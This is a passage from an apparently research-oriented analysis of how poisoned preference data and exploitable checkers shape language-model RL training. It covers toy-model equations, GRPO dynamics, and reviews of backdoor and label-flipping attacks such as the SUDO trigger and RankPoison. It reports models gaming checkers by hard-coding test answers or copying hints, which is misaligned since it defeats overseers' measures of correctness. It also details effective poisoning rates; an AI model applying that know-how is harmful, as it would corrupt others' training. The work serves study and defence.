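The best policy is therefore the starting policy multiplied by e^(reward/β) and normalized. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

In the toy model, training to convergence with penalty β gives exactly the same policy as stopping an unpenalized run at t = 1/β, so β = 0.1 matches t = 10. The log-odds of praise end at their starting value plus b/β. Praise appears in 1.2 per cent of responses with β = 0.2, 13 per cent with β = 0.1 and 96 per cent with β = 0.05. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the share of good responses by less than 0.02 percentage points. A developer who compared finished runs at different penalties would therefore see another apparent takeover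 after saturation, this time as β decreases.

Under the natural gradient, the penalized policy at any time t is identical to the unpenalized policy at the earlier time (1 − e^(−βt))/β. The penalized run therefore follows the same path more and more slowly, approaching the policy that the unpenalized run reaches at time 1/β. The penalty limits clean quality and praise by the same rule, so it can't remove one and leave the other.

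This fits what Gao and colleagues found, that a penalty affected clean reward much as early stopping did, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. They also saw a wider gap between proxy and clean reward with a penalty. That gap cannot arise in the toy model, where equal divergence means an identical policy, so the equivalence between a penalty and early stopping is only approximate for real training.

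### What the model predicts

Under the natural gradient, praise reaches half of responses at

t = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / b

The time to onset depends only on the bonus, b, and the starting prevalence. Halving the bonus doubles the wait. Making the feature ten times rarer adds 4.6 units to the wait when b = 0.5, but under the ordinary gradient it makes the wait about ten times longer.

Starting prevalence can therefore matter a lot even when it is too low to measure. Suppose one policy praises the brand in 0.1 per cent of responses and another in 0.001 per cent. A check of 256 samples would probably find no praise from either policy. Under the natural gradient, however, the first would praise the brand in half of its responses at t = 13.8, and the second at t = 23.0.

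*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some experimental support. Of eight off-the-shelf models, only two learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on a task with a loophole. The researchers then added a fine-tuning stage beforehand, using about 15,600 examples, 1.2 per cent of which showed cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but all learned to exploit the loophole within 100 steps. In three small models, cheating also began earlier when a larger share of the examples showed it. The examples plausibly raised the log-odds of cheating from extremely low to very low, though they may also have taught the models other things that helped.

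### What it assumes away

Training in the toy model only reweights behaviours that the policy already has, which is sometimes a fair description of RL fine-tuning. Barzdukas and colleagues first taught a one-billion-parameter model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" otherwise. Alice solved questions tagged A and refused those tagged B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A-tagged questions made the model answer as Alice almost always, and its accuracy on the same questions tagged B fell from 40 per cent to zero. However, the researchers designed the model to be a mixture, and an ordinary policy may not divide so neatly.

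A real network also produces every response with the same parameters, so an update that favours one response changes the probability of others. In the toy model, two responses with equal reward always keep the same probability ratio. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives how that ratio changes in a general policy when an automatic checker rewards some wrong answers as if they were correct. The ratio can drift because of what the paper calls hack bias, in which wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so they reinforce themselves more as they become more common. It can also drift through leakage, in which an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also shifts probability between correct answers and accepted wrong ones. Leakage can favour either group, and if it favours correct answers strongly enough,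 the share of wrong ones shrinks.

In one of Deng and colleagues' coding environments, a program could earn full reward by passing only the visible example tests. At first, most programs that did so were ordinary failed attempts, and very few hard-coded the examples' answers. Because both kinds earned the same reward, the toy model predicts that hard-coding would stay in the minority, but it came to dominate. This may be because hard-coding carries over from one problem to the next, while a failed attempt passes the visible tests by luck.

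Praise and quality may also be correlated at the start. Under the natural gradient, the log-odds of praise always grow at a rate equal to the average reward of responses with praise minus that of responses without it. If praise at first appeared only in good answers, this difference would start at 1.3 and shrink to 0.5 as the answers without praise caught up in quality. The feature would then grow fastest while clean reward was rising, which is the opposite of dormancy. For a late takeover, the difference would have to widen when clean gains run out, and nothing in the toy model makes that happen.

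Finally, training in the model is smooth, as if the policy drew infinitely many samples. With 128 responses per step and praise in one response per thousand, 88 per cent of steps contain no praise, so the bonus has no effect on those updates. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) shows that a natural policy gradient with noisy sampled rewards follows the replicator equation plus a random drift, so identical set-ups can give different onsets. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per prompt could make cheating start earlier, which makes sense if early growth depends on a rare behaviour appearing in the samples.

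## Can flattening clean gains speed a poisoned feature up, or slow it down?

Once clean reward levels off, a poisoned feature can spread faster, slow down or stop, because real training procedures link the two in several ways. In the toy model, quality and praise for Coca-Cola grew independently, so the point at which quality levelled off had no effect on praise. In real training, the effect depends a lot on whether the poison adds points to a clean score or makes a pass/fail checker accept wrong answers.

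### Dividing rewards by their spread

One such link is that GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. When some answers to a prompt are good and others bad, a half-point bonus for praising the brand is a small part of the spread in rewards. Once all the answers are about equally good, the same bonus may be most of the spread.

Write s for the standard deviation of the proxy reward in a group. After the division, praise gives an answer a lead of b/s over an equally good answer without it, and under the natural gradient the log-odds of praise rise at that rate. The square of s is roughly the variance of the clean reward plus the variance that the bonus itself creates. With a bonus of 0.5, the lead is:

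| Clean spread | Very large group, praise in 0.1% of answers | Group of eight, praise in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 3.0 |

When the clean spread falls from 1 to 0.1, the lead grows about tenfold in a very large group but only about fivefold in a group of eight. One praising answer among eight widens the spread by itself, which caps the lead at 3.0 however similar the clean scores are. The acceleration also shrinks as praise becomes more common. In a very large group with a clean spread of 0.1, the lead is 4.9 at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent and 2.8 at 10 per cent.

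If the clean scores tie exactly, the size of the bonus stops mattering. When seven of eight answers earn the same reward and the eighth earns slightly more, the eighth gets a normalized score of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether the extra reward is 0.5 or 0.05. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same limit for language-model agents that earn a small extra reward at every step of a task. If the main reward barely varies within a group, the extra reward determines the update and its weight drops out of the formula. Normalized scores in that study reached magnitudes of 5 to 9 because the training software pooled up to 200 steps into one group, where a single unusual value can score as high as 14.

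Researchers have also seen this magnification in ordinary training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 produce about the same updates as 0, 0.5 and 1. In a diagnostic run, the policy improved faster and reached a higher peak without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats the reward as true quality plus noise, and finds that the division amplifies the noise when answers differ little in quality. Removing it improved both quality and variety under a reward learned from preferences, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. The division should strengthen a brand bonus more than it strengthens noise, because the bonus pushes the policy in the same direction in every batch.

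The division can determine whether a policy learns a minor reward at all. In an experiment in *GDPO* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The format was correct 4.7 per cent of the time before training. Averaged over five runs, it was correct 76 per cent of the time after GRPO and never correct after GRPO without the division, although accuracy on the calls was about the same (30 and 29 per cent). The experiment is only an analogy for poisoning, because format is a legitimate goal, correct format was much more common at the start than a planted feature would need to be, and the model was still far from mastering the task at 30 per cent accuracy.

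### Faster in steps, but the same path

The division changes the size of a prompt's update but not its direction. So in the toy model, with very large groups, the policy passes through the same combinations of quality and praise with or without the division. When 99 per cent of answers are good, 2 per cent praise the brand either way.

Dividing by the spread changes only how many steps each part of the path takes. Without the division, a policy that starts with 99 per cent good answers and one that starts with 20 per cent both need 13.8 units of time before half of their answers praise the brand. With it, the first needs about 1.6 units and the second 3.4. As the causal claim predicts, the policy with less left to learn takes up the feature sooner. A developer who stops after a fixed number of steps would therefore get more praise from the policy that started out better, but one who stops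 at a given level of clean reward would get the same amount with or without the division.

Training on a mix of prompts can also change whether flattening speeds the feature up or slows it down. Prompts the policy has mastered have small reward spreads, so dividing by the spread gives their updates extra weight relative to prompts it is still learning. If praise learned on easy prompts carries over to hard ones, the feature could spread through the whole policy while average clean reward is still rising.

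Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how far each update moves the policy. Under the natural gradient, a small update produces a KL divergence proportional to the variance of the reward, so the division gives every update the same divergence. In the toy model, praise accounts for 0.3 per cent of the first 0.93 nats of divergence from the starting policy, about four fifths of the divergence between 1.58 and 1.89 nats, and nearly all of it after that. On a plot against KL divergence, like those Gao and colleagues drew, praise would seem to increase only after quality had finished improving, even without the division.

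### Ties in best-of-n

Small differences in reward can decide which sample best-of-n keeps, even though it doesn't rescale rewards. Suppose the clean scores of 32 samples are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one sample also earns a bonus of 0.5. That sample wins 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent without the bonus. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it wins 99.5 per cent of the time.

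Suppose that praise starts at 0.1 per cent and that fine-tuning reproduces the winners perfectly. With the wide spread, praise would still be below 2 per cent after three rounds. With the narrow spread, it would reach 3 per cent after one round, 64 per cent after two and nearly 100 per cent after three. Selection may narrow the spread from round to round, because the winners are more alike than the samples they came from. Praise could therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly, in which case flattening would have caused a late takeover.

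### Limited room in an answer

Diminishing returns can make a poisoned feature truly dormant when it competes with useful content for limited space. Suppose w words of useful content earn 2 × (1 − e^(−w/50)) points and each word of praise, the poisoned feature, earns 0.01. The first word of content earns about 0.04, four times as much as a word of praise, but after about 69 words of content, another word of praise earns more than another word of content. With a limit of 60 words, the best answer contains no praise. With a limit of 150, it contains 81 words of praise.

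This result depends on rewarding each word of praise. If a single five-word mention earns 0.5 points in total, it is worth 0.1 per word, more than the first word of content, so it belongs in the answer from the start. *Best-of-Venom* was probably closer to this case, since its poisoned comparisons favoured mentioning the target, not mentioning it at length.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric account of what happens when one kind of improvement runs out. In small decision problems, such as finding a way across a grid, the achievable behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and the average of a given reward rises steadily in one direction across it. Climbing the proxy reward as steeply as possible follows a straight path until it meets a face and has to turn. After the turn, the true reward may fall while the proxy keeps rising.

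Karwowski and colleagues used mixtures of the true reward and an unrelated one as proxies, and the true reward fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. This agrees with the causal claim in that running out of room in one direction changes what the policy does next. But the first segment of the policy's path generally points along the proxy reward, including any poisoned part, so the policy moves toward the poisoned feature from the start. They also varied optimization strength instead of following a single run step by step, so their curves aren't evidence about onset.

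### When the feature disappears from the samples

As a policy converges on good answers, its samples tend to become less varied, so the poisoned feature may stop appearing and earning its bonus. If 0.1 per cent of answers contain the feature, 0.8 per cent of groups of eight will include it. If only 0.01 per cent do, that falls to 0.08 per cent.

Clean progress can cause such a drop. Suppose that in the toy model the policy only ever puts praise in bad answers. A bad answer with praise earns 0.5 points, more than a plain bad answer but less than a good one, which earns 1 point. Under the natural gradient, the share of answers with praise rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent at t = 1.4, then falls to 0.025 per cent by t = 6 and 0.003 per cent by t = 10. At that point, about one in 3,700 groups of eight answers would contain praise.

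If a poisoned feature appears mainly in poor answers, rapid clean progress may prevent it from taking over. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a feature that fits into good answers, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did.

### When the checker accepts hacks as correct answers

The poison discussed so far adds points to a clean score. A pass/fail checker can instead accept some wrong answers and give them the same reward as correct ones. If every answer in a group passes, GRPO makes no update from that group, even if some of the answers are wrong. *PAPO* (2026) reports that as a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy levelled off, the share of its samples that produced no update rose from about 40 to 69 per cent. An additive bonus could break those ties, but a hack that earns the same reward as a correct answer can't.

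Moya and colleagues analyse this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They divide responses into correct ones (G), hacks that the checker accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). They assume the checker never rejects a correct response. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The proxy reward is p and the clean reward is p(1 − q). Training follows the exact gradient of p, in steps small enough to treat as continuous.

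#### When reward rises and correctness falls

Differentiating p(1 − q) gives

rate of change of correctness = (1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q)

The first term is the correctness gained by getting more answers accepted, and the second is the correctness lost as hacks replace correct answers. According to Proposition 3.1 in the paper, training produces a later policy with higher reward and lower correctness than an earlier one exactly when the loss exceeds the gain at some point in the run.

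Suppose the checker accepts 80 per cent of answers, 20 per cent of the accepted answers are hacks, and an update raises acceptance by one percentage point. If the hacked share stays the same, correctness rises by 0.8 points. If the hacked share rises by 0.5 points, that removes 0.4 points of the gain, so correctness still improves. If it rises by 1.5 points, the loss is 1.2 points and correctness falls.

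Hacking can therefore grow the whole time clean reward is rising. Clean reward peaks when the loss from hacking is growing as fast as the gain from real improvement, much as in the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted.

#### What makes the hacked share grow

For each group of responses, let g be the gradient of the log-probability of that group, meaning the change to the model's parameters that makes the group more likely fastest. The log-odds of hacks against correct answers then change at the rate (g_H − g_G) · (gradient of p). Because the probabilities of the three groups add up to 1, the gradient of p can be written as

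p(1 − p) × [(1 − q)·g_G + q·g_H − g_N]

Substituting this and collecting terms gives the growth equation:

rate of change of log-odds = p(1 − p) × [(g_H − g_G) · (g_G − g_N) + q × |g_H − g_G|²]

The first term in the brackets is leakage, which is positive when it favours hacks and negative when it favours correct answers. The second is hack bias, which is the hacked share times |g_H − g_G|² and so is never negative. By Proposition 3.2, the hacked share grows exactly when the sum of the two terms is positive. If leakage is −1 and |g_H − g_G|² is 4, the hacked share grows only if it is already above 25 per cent.

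Moya and colleagues tested this in a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the policy sees a prompt and picks one of a fixed set of responses. They used eight prompts, each with 16 responses of each type. At the start, the checker accepted two thirds of the policy's answers and leakage was about −1. Hack bias was four times the hacked share.

| Starting hacked share | Leakage + hack bias at the start | Correctness during training |
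|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | Rose throughout |
| 30% | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | +1.0 | Fell throughout |

A policy with neural-network features showed the same three patterns. Further runs kept the starting hacked share at 30 per cent and changed only the rejected responses, which set the starting leakage to +1, −1 or −3. Correctness began to fall early, later, or not at all. It can therefore peak at very different times in two runs that start with the same acceptance rate and number of hacks.

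#### Why saturation slows the drift

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies the whole growth rate. It is 0.25 when the checker accepts half of the answers, 0.09 at 90 per cent and 0.0099 at 99 per cent. If the bracketed term stays the same, the log-odds of hacking change about 25 times more slowly at 99 per cent acceptance than at 50 per cent. In the toy model, by contrast, the log-odds of praise kept growing at the same rate after quality had saturated, because praise still earned extra reward. A hack that earns the same reward as a correct answer is most likely to spread while acceptance is still rising.

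GRPO divides the update by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which only slightly weakens this damping. In a group of eight answers with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by it multiplies the update by between 2 and 3, so it offsets the damping by a factor of 1.5 at most. At 99 per cent acceptance, all eight answers pass in 92 per cent of groups, and those groups produce no update.

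Rare hacks face a further obstacle if each response has its own logit. In an example with one response of each type, Moya and colleagues find that the log-odds of the hack relative to the correct response change at the rate (1 − p) × (P(H) − P(G)), where p is the probability that a response is accepted, and P(H) and P(G) are the probabilities of the hack and the correct response. If the policy produces the correct response half the time and the hack once in a thousand, the log-odds fall, but more slowly as acceptance rises. This happens because of the ordinary gradient, since the natural gradient would keep the ratio of the two probabilities fixed.

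#### The language-model experiment

Moya and colleagues also trained the language model Qwen2-0.5B to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt. The checker tested only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt.

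In the main setup, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The share of accepted answers that were hacks rose from 56.2 to 97.8 per cent. These measures moved in the same directions in all five repeats. With a different fine-tuning mixture, correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5 per cent.

These runs show that GRPO can replace correct answers with hacks even when both earn the same reward. But hacks made up 39 per cent of all responses at the start, so the runs don't show how a rare planted feature would behave. The hacks were also probably easier to produce, since they required copying a hint rather than translating six digits.

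The researchers reversed the outcome from the same starting point by checking accepted answers for correctness and adjusting each update to oppose the hacks they found. Final correctness was 97.2 per cent, or 95.2 per cent when they checked only a quarter of the accepted answers. The paper proves that training records alone can't, in general, provide the information these audits do.

### Why clean reward flattened matters

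In the growth equation, the drift slows when the checker accepts nearly everything. Clean reward can flatten before that, once a policy has solved all the problems it can. If it solves 40 per cent of problems, p(1 − p) is 0.24, close to its maximum.

If a policy makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve, and seven fail while one hacks the checker, the hack gets a push of +2.65. On a problem the policy has mastered, the same hack gets no push, because the seven correct answers pass too. The pressure towards hacking therefore remains if clean gains flatten because the policy can't solve the problems that are left, but disappears if they flatten because it has mastered them all. Even in the first case, the flattening doesn't create the pressure, since a successful hack on a hard problem would have received the same push at step 1.

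*Countdown-Code* reports that some models' clean reward on the arithmetic task levelled off before they turned to cheating, while other models produced fewer correct solutions as cheating spread. The plateaus fit the claim that flattening clean gains promotes cheating, but the declines suggest that cheating displaced correct answers the models could still produce. The experiment didn't vary when clean reward saturated, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

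A test of the causal claim therefore has to control both when and why clean reward stops rising. Clean reward could flatten because the problems are easy or because the model has reached the limit of its ability, and under a pass/fail checker these two causes should affect hacking differently.

### Abrupt changes that don't need saturation

Policies can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to the poison or to clean reward running out. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of such changes. They model learning as a trade-off between regret, which is how far a policy's reward falls short of the best achievable, and complexity, measured by a quantity called the local learning coefficient. After n episodes, the theory favours the policy with the lowest value of

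n × regret + complexity × log n

A simple policy with high regret can dominate early, because log n is large relative to n when n is small. Later, a more complex policy with lower regret takes over. If its complexity is 100 higher and its regret is 0.1 lower, the switch comes after about 9,100 episodes. If its regret is only 0.05 lower, the switch comes after about 19,800.

This theory can be applied to poison by comparing a policy that does the task with one that also praises the brand. When training switches from the first to the second depends on how much reward and complexity the praise adds. If it adds the same amount of each at every level of clean quality, saturation doesn't affect the timing, and a sudden late takeover could happen without saturation causing it. The theory could also predict early exploitation, since simple policies come first and mentioning a brand may be much simpler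 than answering well.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a neural network that steers a mouse to cheese in a 13-by-13 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner. The policy first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and collected the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret stayed roughly flat within each stage and dropped sharply between stages. Across 25 models, average estimated complexity rose from 28 to 126 to 329. Some training settings skipped the middle stage. The experiment involved no language model and no poisoned reward. Elliott and colleagues also say that the link between their theory and ordinary gradient training has yet to be worked out.

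*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports an abrupt late change in two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on programming problems with a reward they could hack. For about the first 10 steps, the models tried to hack the reward and failed. They then went back to solving the problems legitimately until about step 25, when they began hacking again, this time successfully. The pattern held across five repeats for each model.

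The paper suggests that the legitimate attempts taught the models what a passing answer looks like, which made the later hacks work. If so, cutting legitimate progress short would have delayed or prevented the hacking, whereas the late-takeover hypothesis predicts that the hacking would have started sooner.

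## What happened during training when preference data was poisoned?

The mechanisms described so far allow almost any timing, so the question needs experimental evidence. In several experiments, researchers corrupted preference comparisons and then trained a policy on the result. Most of this work dates from 2023 and 2024 and used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by present standards. The researchers wanted to know whether the attacks worked, so they mostly measured the policy at the end of training. Those who measured it more often did not log clean reward and prevalence together from step to step. The closest available evidence is a comparison of policies trained for one, two and three epochs (passes through the training prompts).

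### A backdoor that needed a second epoch

Rando and Tramèr poisoned preference data to reward harmful answers to prompts containing "SUDO". Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to make the reward model prefer the more harmful answer on most triggered prompts, but one epoch of PPO needed about 5 per cent to carry the backdoor into the policy, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. At 3 per cent, one epoch failed. Two epochs succeeded, but the backdoor was weaker than after one epoch at 5 per cent.

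The backdoor emerged during reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, without PPO, didn't produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts, even when 10 per cent of the data was poisoned. But Rando and Tramèr report results only for the finished policies. The backdoor could have taken over late or grown steadily, and either would explain why the second epoch mattered.

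In a late takeover, the policy would spend the first epoch learning to refuse, because at 3 per cent poison, 97 of every 100 training prompts reward a harmless answer. It would probably learn to refuse prompts with the trigger too. Once it refused nearly everything, the ordinary prompts would produce smaller updates, while a harmful answer to a triggered prompt would still get a higher reward than a refusal. The policy would then learn the poisoned behaviour in the second epoch.

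Steady growth could produce a rapid rise without any such release. Suppose a policy starts by giving harmful answers to 1 per cent of triggered prompts, and each epoch adds 3 to the log-odds. The share would be 17 per cent after one epoch and 80 per cent after two. Rando and Tramèr's measurements would make this rise look more sudden than it was, because they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Under greedy decoding, a behaviour with a 17 per cent chance would hardly ever appear, while one with an 80 per cent chance would appear nearly every time.

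The poison had less effect at 3 per cent than at 5 per cent, even though the policy trained on more triggered prompts, about 2,550 over two epochs against about 2,130 in one epoch at 5 per cent. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. In the toy model, this would happen if the bonus was smaller at 3 per cent. Results from Rando and Tramèr's reward models suggest that it was. On triggered test pairs, the seven-billion-parameter model agreed with the human label 38 per cent of the time at 3 per cent poison and 28 per cent at 5 per cent.

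A further experiment is modest evidence against the causal claim. When Rando and Tramèr put all the poison into conversations about murder, a 3 per cent poisoning rate was enough to implant the backdoor, apparently still with a single epoch, although the backdoor barely extended to other harmful topics. The policy had about as much clean training as in the failed run, so clean gains should have flattened at about the same point, but the poison was concentrated differently.

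### Three rounds of best-of-n

Baumgärtner and colleagues give the only figures here that track a poisoned feature through successive stages of one training process. They ran 24 attacks, covering six targets, two tones (positive and negative) and two datasets (conversations with an assistant, and questions and answers from Reddit). They counted an attack as successful if mentions of the target in the intended tone tended to increase and reached at least 10 per cent after three rounds, and 18 attacks succeeded. In ten attacks, all with a positive tone, the target appeared in at least 95 per cent of replies by the end. In five, all with a negative tone, such mentions ended at 3 per cent or less.

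For seven of the attacks, the table shows the share of replies that mention the target in the desired tone. The second column shows how often the poisoned reward model preferred a poisoned rewrite to the answer people had originally chosen.

| Target, tone and dataset | Reward model prefers poison | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola, positive, assistant | 97.0% | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
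| Refugees, positive, assistant | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Shell, negative, assistant | 86.7% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| Coca-Cola, negative, assistant | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Refugees, positive, Reddit | 91.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Coca-Cola, positive, Reddit | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Shell, negative, Reddit | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

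If the takeover came late, the share should stay flat for a round or two and then jump, but this pattern is rare in the data. In 16 of the 24 attacks, the share at least doubled after one round. In the negative Shell attack on the assistant data, the odds of a mention grew by factors of 3.5, 4.2 and 4.8, which is close to steady growth, although the percentages alone look like a late jump. In the positive Refugees attack on Reddit, most of the growth came early. The odds grew 3.8-fold in the first round, then by only about a quarter in the second and a fifth in the third.

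The negative Coca-Cola attack on the assistant data comes closest to late takeover. Its rate barely rose in the first round, from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent, and then roughly quadrupled. But the first rise is only about seven replies on a test set of 2,354 prompts, so chance could easily have hidden real growth in that round.

These percentages count only the reply that the poisoned reward model ranked highest for each prompt, so they overstate how often the policy's samples mention the target. If fine-tuning copies the top-ranked replies faithfully, the percentage for one round is roughly the share of all samples that mention the target after the next round. For the positive Coca-Cola attack on the assistant data, that share would be about 8 per cent after one round, 56 per cent after two and 97 per cent after three. Measured across all samples, the feature would look more dormant than it does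 in the table, but its growth would be the same.

#### What the two thresholds mean

Baumgärtner and colleagues identify two thresholds in these results. With one exception, attacks succeeded only if the reward model preferred the poisoned rewrite at least 82.8 per cent of the time. The exception, the negative Coca-Cola attack on the assistant data, just qualified as a success with a reward model at 71.4 per cent. All attacks succeeded when more than 5.3 per cent of replies mentioned the target before the first round.

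Neither threshold predicts the outcome on its own. Three attacks failed although their reward models were above 82.8 per cent, and six succeeded from a starting share below 5.3 per cent, the highest starting share among the failures. Even attacks that were similar on both measures could end differently. The positive Refugees attack on the assistant data started at 3.1 per cent with a reward model at 95.4 per cent, and ended at 99.7 per cent. The positive Coca-Cola attack on Reddit started at 3.2 per cent with a reward model at 94.0 per cent, but ended at 6.1 per cent. A possible reason is that the researchers tested the reward models on polished rewrites, and the policy's own samples may differ in many other ways that affect the reward. On Reddit, where replies are long and varied, those differences may often outweigh the bonus for the poisoned feature.

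The starting share was also artificial, because Baumgärtner and colleagues had put the poisoned answers into the data for the initial supervised fine-tuning, where they made up 2.3 per cent of the assistant examples and 5.1 per cent of the Reddit ones. The policy had therefore been trained on many examples of the rewarded behaviour before the first round of selection. This helps explain the quick uptake, and it means the experiment can't show how long a feature would stay dormant if the attacker could corrupt only the reward model.

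Across the attacks, the correlation between the reward model's preference for the poison and the share of desired mentions grew from round to round. This fits the toy model's formula, in which a feature's log-odds equal their starting value plus the bonus multiplied by time. Under the formula, early differences between attacks come largely from their starting values, and later differences come increasingly from the size of the bonus.

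#### No clean quality by round

The appendices to *Best-of-Venom* plot how the reward model's scores shifted over the rounds, but those scores are the proxy reward, so they don't show how clean reward changed. Clean quality might have flattened within the first round, since the researchers chose best-of-n partly because it converges quickly. In that case, most of the growth in the first round could have come after clean quality flattened, so it would not contradict late takeover.

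In a side experiment, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's samples. Both before and after the first round, the clean model seldom chose a reply that mentioned the target, although such replies existed and the poisoned reward model preferred them. It chose them often only when most samples mentioned the target. So in the early rounds, mentioning the target seems to have lowered quality, or at least not improved it, but the policy learned to do it anyway.

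The failed attacks also don't fit late takeover. In the negative Shell attack on Reddit, the share rose from 5.3 to 6.6 per cent and then fell to 3.0, although the reward model preferred the poisoned rewrite 91.6 per cent of the time. In the negative Coca-Cola and Planned Parenthood attacks on Reddit, the share also rose and then fell. If clean quality did flatten in these runs, the poisoned feature still didn't take over.

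### Longer answers while safety improved

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested RankPoison, an attack that makes the reward model favour long answers by swapping preference labels, without changing the prompts or answers. Among pairs whose rejected answer is longer, RankPoison keeps those whose two answers a clean reward model scores about equally, then flips the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length. The researchers flipped 5 per cent of the labels in a safety dataset and trained LLaMA-7B on it with PPO for one epoch.

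| Policy | Average answer length (tokens) | Clean reward | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 63.1 | 2.54 | 7.4% |
| Random label flips | 73.5 | 2.26 | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 2.69 | 9.9% |

With RankPoison, answers became 36 per cent longer and clean reward ended slightly higher than without poison. Clean reward did not fall as this feature spread, so a developer watching for the rise and fall of an overoptimization curve would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Harmful answers became somewhat more common, though.

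Wang and colleagues trained policies for one, two and three epochs against the same poisoned reward model. Training beyond the default single epoch made answers longer and reduced the share of harmful ones. The planted feature, answer length, therefore kept growing while a clean measure was still improving, which is evidence against the idea that it stays dormant until clean gains flatten. The researchers conclude that longer PPO training makes a model more vulnerable to this attack.

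The evidence is coarse because each curve has only three points, and nothing shows what happened during the first epoch. Length is also an unusual feature because every answer has some, so the policy doesn't have to find it by chance, and PPO can lengthen answers a few tokens at a time. PPO has no similarly gradual way to reinforce a brand name that appears in one answer per thousand. Longer refusals may also be safer, in which case the two measures would rise together for reasons that don't apply to most poison.

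A second version of the attack, which targeted something closer to a discrete feature, flipped 5 per cent of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks reached 76 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for a policy trained without poison. The researchers report only the finished policies, so it is unknown when during training the increase happened.

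RankPoison also needed at least 3 per cent poison to work. At 1 per cent, PPO didn't lengthen the answers. But the reward model's test scores were a poor guide to what the policy would learn. The clean reward model preferred the longer of two answers 41.5 per cent of the time, and the poisoned one 50.2 per cent, which amounts to no preference. The poison had mostly removed a preference for shorter answers, and this was enough to change the policy a good deal. When the researchers varied how long they trained the reward model, the version that favoured length most often on test pairs produced the policy with the shortest answers.

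When Wang and colleagues limited the poison to questions containing the word "How", the average answer to those questions grew from 65 to 81 tokens. Answers to other questions also grew, from 62 to 71 tokens, which would help a developer who monitors only ordinary prompts detect the poisoning. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, by contrast, average clean reward on ordinary prompts stayed steady however much poison they used.

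### The same clean data, different onsets

Experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO) can roughly test the causal claim, because researchers can vary the poison while keeping the clean part of the training nearly the same. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor like Rando and Tramèr's in seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, and measured it after two, three, four and five epochs. Their poison score is the difference between the scores a clean reward model gives a policy's answers with and without the trigger. A poison score near zero means the trigger has little or no effect.

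They chose the poisoned pairs in two ways. One was random. The other, which they call DPO score-based selection, first trains a policy on clean data and then flips the labels on the pairs where that policy most strongly favours the chosen answer. These are the scores for Llama 2:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, random | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
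| 4%, random | 0.41 | 1.67 | 3.09 | 3.02 |
| 5%, random | 2.12 | 2.26 | 3.61 | 4.26 |
| 0.5%, selected | 0.78 | 2.09 | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| 4%, selected | 5.42 | 5.79 | 6.33 | 5.55 |

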